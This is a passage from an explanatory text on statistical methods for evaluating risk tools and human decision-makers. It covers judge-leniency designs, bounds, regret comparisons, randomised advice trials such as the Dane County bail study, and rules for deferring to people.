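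Arnold and colleagues assume that judges affect misconduct only through release, but bail in New York could violate this assumption. The data count defendants as released whether the judge let them go without conditions or they paid bail. Defendants who stand to lose money may be more likely to return than if they had been released without bail, so two judges with equal release rates could produce different outcomes among identical defendants. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier studies that support the assumption, but they cannot confirm it with their own records.

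### When judges rank cases differently

Researchers often use judge leniency to estimate the effects of decisions, for example whether detention makes people more likely to commit crimes later. They compare the outcomes of people assigned to strict and lenient judges, and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in detention rates. This gives the effect on marginal defendants, whose detention depends on which judge they get.

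The calculation assumes monotonicity, which means that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge would. Otherwise, the extra people the strict judge detains are partly offset by others whom only the lenient judge detains. A weaker version, average monotonicity, allows some exceptions but requires each person's likelihood of detention to rise, on the whole, with judges' detention rates.

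Mungan shows that differences in skill can violate even the weaker version. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants would miss court, and judges try to detain only those 30. The judges have no prior leaning towards detention or release, and the evidence they see is symmetric, Mungan's term for evidence that is equally informative about both kinds of defendant. Each judge then makes both types of mistake at the same rate, which in the table is 10% for a careful judge and 30% for a careless one.

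| | Detained, of 30 who would miss court | Detained, of 70 who would return | Total detained | Missed court after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 27 | 7 | 34 | 3 |
| Careless judge | 21 | 21 | 42 | 9 |

The careless judge detains more people and so looks stricter, but is less likely to detain a defendant who would miss court. The standard calculation would divide 6 extra missed appearances by 8 extra detentions, giving an estimate that each detention causes 0.75 missed appearances. This estimate has the wrong sign, because detention prevents a defendant from missing court. With an outcome such as later employment, an estimate with the wrong sign could look plausible.

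Researchers usually cannot detect such violations, because each defendant appears before only one judge and nobody sees what the others would have decided. One recent test can detect some of them, but it requires the decision-makers' error rates, which are often unavailable. It also checks for violations in groups, while average monotonicity has to hold for each person.

Where researchers can check for violations, they find them. Mungan describes a study of radiologists in which those who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, like the careless judge in the example. Another study, which used panels of several judges voting on the same case, found that about 4% to 11% of cases may have violated average monotonicity. Its author argued that violations on this scale would not cause large biases, but had to assume that judges would vote the same way if they decided alone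 and that the effects of their decisions did not vary too much between people.

Mungan's result is theoretical, so it does not show how common the problem is in bail hearings. Average monotonicity can hold if judges have strong presumptions that differ enough to outweigh differences in how they read the evidence. The panel data came from criminal cases, where the presumption of innocence is strong, so violations may be more common elsewhere. The law requires bail judges to release most defendants, which may give them a strong presumption too, but average monotonicity would still need support from evidence about how they decide.

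Many of the methods for evaluating models do not require monotonicity. The table shows what each one needs.

| Method | Random assignment and no other effect of the judge | Judges rank cases alike | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction, with the lenient judge deciding first | Yes | No | A release rate no higher than the lenient judge's |
| Contraction, as a test of the model alone | Yes | No | The model would detain everyone the lenient judge detained |
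| Bounds from a lenient judge's cases | Yes | No | None |
| Extrapolation to a 100% release rate | Yes | No | The right curve |
| Risk among people only lenient judges release | Yes | Yes | None |
| Effect of detention on marginal defendants | Yes | Yes, at least on average | None |
| Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates for the whole court | No | No | Detained and released defendants with the same predicted risk are alike, or differ by a limited amount |

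Arnold and colleagues emphasise that extrapolation needs no model of how judges decide, but differences in skill can still distort the curve. The careful judge in the earlier example releases 66 people, of whom 4.5% miss court, and the careless judge releases 58, of whom 15.5% do. A straight line through these two points gives a misconduct rate of −42% if everyone were released, when the true rate is 30%. With 265 judges, differences in skill may average out, but only if the most lenient judges are not unusually good or bad at spotting risk. Bounds remain valid whether or not these differences average out. From the careful judge's records, the overall rate must lie between 3% and 37%, and from the careless judge's, between 9% and 51%, so it must lie between 9% and 37%.

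## Comparing a model with the people it would advise or replace

A bank choosing between a model and its loan officers needs to know which would make better decisions, not exactly how accurate each one is. The comparison can be easier to make, because some of the missing outcomes affect both in the same way.

D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. The company could see how a loan turned out when an officer had approved it and the model would have refused it, but not when the officer had refused it and the model would have approved it. The comparison was incomplete only for this second kind of disagreement.

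### Why cases that both would refuse drop out

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants. Its officers approved 700 of them, and a proposed model would also approve 700, but not all the same people.

| Officers | Model | Applicants | Would default with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approves | 600 | 40 |
| Approved | Refuses | 100 | 30 |
| Refused | Approves | 100 | unknown (a) |
| Refused | Refuses | 200 | unknown (b) |

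A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The number of correct decisions is then:

officers: 560 + 70 + a + b = 630 + a + b

model: 560 + 30 + (100 − a) + b = 690 − a + b

model − officers: 60 − 2a

Without any assumptions about a and b, the officers' accuracy is between 63% and 93%, and the model's is between 59% and 89%. The model is between 14 points worse and 6 points better than the officers, because b describes the same 200 people in both cases and cancels when we subtract one accuracy from the other. Subtracting one range from the other gives a wider result, from 34 points worse to 26 points better, but those extremes require b to be 200 for one and zero for the other.

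Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed this approach. They call the new policy's performance minus the current policy's the regret, so for accuracy a positive regret favours the new policy. If T = 1 means that the model would approve the loan, the general formula for a lender is:

regret = P(T = 1, D = 0, Y(1) = 0) − P(T = 1, D = 0, Y(1) = 1) + P(T = 0, D = 1, Y(1) = 1) − P(T = 0, D = 1, Y(1) = 0)

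The paper's version has the opposite signs because it suits decisions such as medical testing, where the right choice is to select people who have the condition. Every term in both versions concerns a disagreement. The records give the last two terms and the sum of the first two, which is the share of applicants whom only the model would approve.

The benefit is clearer if we assume that refused applicants are between one and four times as risky as approved applicants whom the model treats the same way. Then a is between 7 and 27, and b is between 60 and 200. The officers' accuracy is between 70% and 86%, and the model's is between 72% and 88%. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which is more accurate. But the regret is between 0.7 and 4.7 points, so the bank would know that the model is more accurate than its officers.

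The method works with any of the earlier ways of bounding refused applicants' risk, and its conclusion still depends on that bound. The new policy must also use only recorded covariates. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the direct method could establish a difference in true positive rates up to a Λ of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the older method of subtracting separate ranges. In small samples, the older method's wider intervals contained the true difference more often because they left more room for estimation error.

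### Measures that benefit less or not at all

The direct method narrows the range for accuracy, expected costs and negative predictive value (among the people a policy refuses, the share who would not have had the outcome). It narrows the range more when there is more uncertainty about the cases both policies would refuse.

These cases do not cancel completely in comparisons of true and false positive rates. For example, the difference between the shares of creditworthy applicants that the two policies approve is (30 − a) / (930 − a − b), which includes b because b affects how many creditworthy applicants there are. Under the same assumption about refused applicants, the model's share is between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points higher than the officers'. Uncertainty about b affects the size of this difference but not which policy approves the larger share.

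Both methods give the same range for the difference in positive predictive value, the share of selected people who have the outcome. For a bank, this is the default rate among the loans it makes. People whom both policies refuse don't enter either policy's rate, so there is no shared unknown to cancel. The officers' default rate is 10%, and the model's is (40 + a) / 700, which could be anywhere from 5.7% to 20%.

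### A health programme

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to a US programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. The data came from the study of the healthcare tool that predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. Doctors had chosen whom to enrol using the tool's score and what they learned from the patient. The proposed alternative would enrol everyone whose predicted cost was above the 55th percentile, without consulting a doctor.

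The researchers allowed for mild hidden confounding, with a Λ of 1.2, and compared the two policies' negative predictive values. The new intervals for the difference excluded zero for patients overall and for every subgroup except white patients under 65, while the old intervals included zero for every group except patients aged 65 and over. The new results suggest that the algorithm would wrongly leave out a larger share of the people it did not enrol. The paper plots both sets of intervals without stating their widths. The new interval also showed a higher expected cost for the algorithm when turning away a sick patient was weighted ten times as heavily as enrolling a healthy one.

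This demonstrates the method but is not good evidence about the programme. The data were a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records, designed to preserve the averages and covariances of the originals. Only about 1% of the patients were enrolled, which would have made the intervals uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and a random 2,000 of the others, raising the enrolment rate to about 18%. A hospital with a 1% enrolment rate could not get rid of its missing outcomes this way.

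### Randomising the advice

An experiment can compare decisions made with and without a model's advice, even if a person must always make the final decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes randomly assigning each case to a person who sees the algorithm's recommendation or to one who does not.

Suppose a bank does this with 2,000 applicants who have the same form as in the original loan example.

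| | Officers alone | Officers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 700 | 750 |
| Repaid | 630 | 678 |
| Defaulted | 70 | 72 |

Officers with advice made two more bad loans. The bank cannot observe how many creditworthy applicants officers refused in each group, but because it assigned applicants at random, both groups should contain the same number of creditworthy people, apart from chance. If that number is N, officers alone wrongly refused N − 630 and officers with advice wrongly refused N − 678, which is 48 fewer whatever N is. After subtracting the two extra bad loans, advice led to 46 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

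The bank still does not know either group's error rate. In the loan example, N is 810, so the officers alone made 250 mistakes. If none of the people they refused would have defaulted, N would be 930 and the officers alone would have made 370 mistakes. The data identify the difference between the groups' totals, but not either total.

The two kinds of mistake need not count equally. If a wrongful refusal costs ℓ times as much as a bad loan, the change in total cost is:

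change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in bad loans − ℓ × change in approvals

D'Amour points out that lenders already track both quantities on the right side of the formula, so a company running such an experiment would not need new data. To use the formula, the company has to state how it weighs the two mistakes, which matters because a default mostly hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

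This method allows officers' decisions to be confounded by any information hidden from the analyst. It assumes that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A judge could violate this assumption by telling a defendant about a high risk score, if that changed the defendant's behaviour directly. The method also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that they judge every decision by what would happen if the person were released. If a defendant would miss court whether or not the judge set bail, the method counts setting bail as correct even though it did not change the outcome.

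### Why the algorithm alone can only be bounded

The experiment has no group in which the algorithm decides alone. Researchers can compute what it would have recommended in every old case, but they cannot see the outcomes for people it would have approved but the officers refused.

With one group of human decisions and no covariates, the range for the difference in cost between the algorithm and the officers has this width:

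width = (1 + ℓ) × P(the officers refuse and the algorithm approves)

If the algorithm approves everyone in the loan example, that share is 30%. When both kinds of mistake count equally, the width is 60 points, so the algorithm's error rate could be up to 30 points higher or lower than the officers'. It is actually 6 points lower, since approving everyone produces 190 mistakes and the officers make 250. But counting mistakes equally can favour a policy that loses money. At the earlier values of $150 for a repaid loan and −$850 for a default, approving everyone would lose $40,000, while the officers earn $35,000.

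Two human groups can narrow the range. Suppose that officers with advice had instead approved 740 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom 620 repaid and 120 defaulted. The results from officers alone show that at least 630 of every 1,000 would repay, and the results from officers with advice show that at least 120 would default. That leaves 250 uncertain and reduces the width of the range to 50 points. Using only the more lenient group, as contraction does, would leave 260 uncertain. The bank cannot simply pool the approved applicants from both groups, because it does not know how many people both groups would have approved.

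### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for bail hearings, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores and other considerations into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

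In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering. In every case the judge also had a police account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or past. The researchers did not have this information, so it could have confounded an ordinary comparison of decisions and outcomes.

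The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Published results cover 1,891 people's first cases, about 40% of the total enrolled. The table shows the 2020 paper's figures for new crimes.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |

The judge granted signature bonds in almost the same share of cases in both groups. With the recommendation, the share of cases in which someone received a signature bond and committed a new crime was 1.1 percentage points lower. The share in which someone received one and committed no new crime was 0.7 points higher, so unnecessary bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. The total share of mistakes was 1.7 points lower, but chance alone could easily move that figure by 7 points in either direction.

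Using slightly updated data and adjusting for covariates, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the advice had no significant effect on the judge's error rate. A modest benefit is still possible, since the simple calculation is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The judge did respond to the advice, agreeing with the recommendation in about 75% of cases when shown it and 70% when not. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the advice made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

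#### The tool and a language model acting alone

The tool would have set bail more often than the judge did. In 20.7% of cases without a recommendation, the judge granted a signature bond where the tool would have set bail. In another 9.4%, the judge set bail where the tool would have granted a signature bond, and only these cases have missing outcomes. With equal costs, the formula gives a width of about 19 points, compared with 60 in the loan example.

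That was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would set unnecessary bail more often than the judge. The two generally did not differ significantly in how many people they would wrongly release. The paper's summary states that replacing the judge with the tool gives worse results, but for new crimes overall this depends on how one weighs the two mistakes. The judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who committed a new crime. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive. A longer preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also reported results for violent crime, where the judge was better at any ratio above 0.35. The tool was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

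The same trial data can be used to assess an algorithm that played no part in the trial. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model released in 2024, the facts the tool uses and asked it to choose between bail and release. Like the tool, Llama 3 set bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. We can infer little from this result about the much stronger models available in 2026, but researchers could test those on the same cases.

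### What a trial leaves open

A trial measures how advice affected the people who received it during the trial. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, most experiments on AI advice have followed people for only a limited time, and some have studied a single decision. People's use of advice may change as they gain experience. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) explains that seeing the correct answer after each case can help people judge their own accuracy and the AI's. A judge gets this feedback only about released defendants, so the judge could learn that a recommendation to release was wrong but would seldom learn that a recommendation to detain was wrong.

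A trial can also underestimate a tool's effect if people apply what they learn from it to cases they decide without it. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation. If the judge learned from the tool's scores to weigh criminal history differently, decisions in the cases without the recommendation would change too. Randomly assigning judges rather than cases would reduce this problem, much as Cooper and colleagues suggested for doctors treating pneumonia, but it would require many more judges.

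The results may not apply elsewhere. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so defendants cannot pay a company a fee to post bail for them. Cash bail may have different effects in other states. Judges in another court may have more or less information that is not in the file. Even in Dane County, the results could change if the tool, the judge or the mix of defendants changed. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their analysis as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final result.

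### Deciding when to defer to a person

An organisation can let a model decide some cases and defer the rest to a person who may have information the model lacks. But a deferral rule that assumes there are no unobserved confounders can assign the model the cases where that information is most valuable.

At each of the two banks with identical records, the officers' 700 loans earn $35,000. A model built on the assumption of unconfoundedness would predict a 10% default rate among refused applicants, which implies that approving everyone would earn $50,000. That is correct at the second bank, where the officers refused people for irrelevant reasons, so that bank should not defer to them. At the first bank, from the original loan example, approving everyone would lose $40,000, so it should defer to its officers.

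One solution is to replace human decisions only if the model would do better even in the worst case. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) applies this idea to learning a policy from past records. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a baseline, across all the treatment probabilities that a chosen limit on hidden confounding allows. The baseline has zero loss relative to itself, so if it is one of the options, another policy is preferable only if it does better in every scenario considered.

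The bank's breakdown value was about 2.7 when the question was whether approving everyone is profitable, but it falls to 1.5 when the officers are the baseline. Approving everyone is better than keeping the officers only if the refused applicants would be profitable by themselves, which requires their default rate to be below 15%, or 1.5 times the approved rate. The bank already earns the profit on the 700 loans the officers approve, so that profit cannot offset losses on the other 300. In this case, showing that the model beats current practice requires a stronger assumption than showing that it makes money.

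The answer also depends on the cost of human review. If each interview costs $20, replacing the officers saves $20,000. Approving everyone is then worthwhile as long as refused applicants are less than about 2.2 times as risky as approved ones. More elaborate methods jointly learn a rule for assigning each case to a person or the algorithm and a rule for what the algorithm does with the cases assigned to it.

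Ben-Michael and colleagues used a worst-case rule to find when the Dane County judge should follow the tool. Under this rule, the judge would follow it only for defendants who were flagged for violence and had fairly high scores for missing court and new crime. This reduced the worst-case difference in error rates by just 0.4 percentage points compared with never following the tool. They did a similar analysis of when to show the judge the recommendation, and the resulting rule reduced the estimated error rate by one percentage point.

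When outcomes are known for every case, a test such as ExpertTest could help identify the types of case in which people have useful information that the model lacks. But a deferral rule also assumes that people will decide the deferred cases as they decided similar ones before. Loan officers who receive only the applications a model passes on may treat the referral as a warning and refuse more of them. They would also see fewer ordinary applicants, which could make it harder to notice what is unusual about the applicants referred to them.
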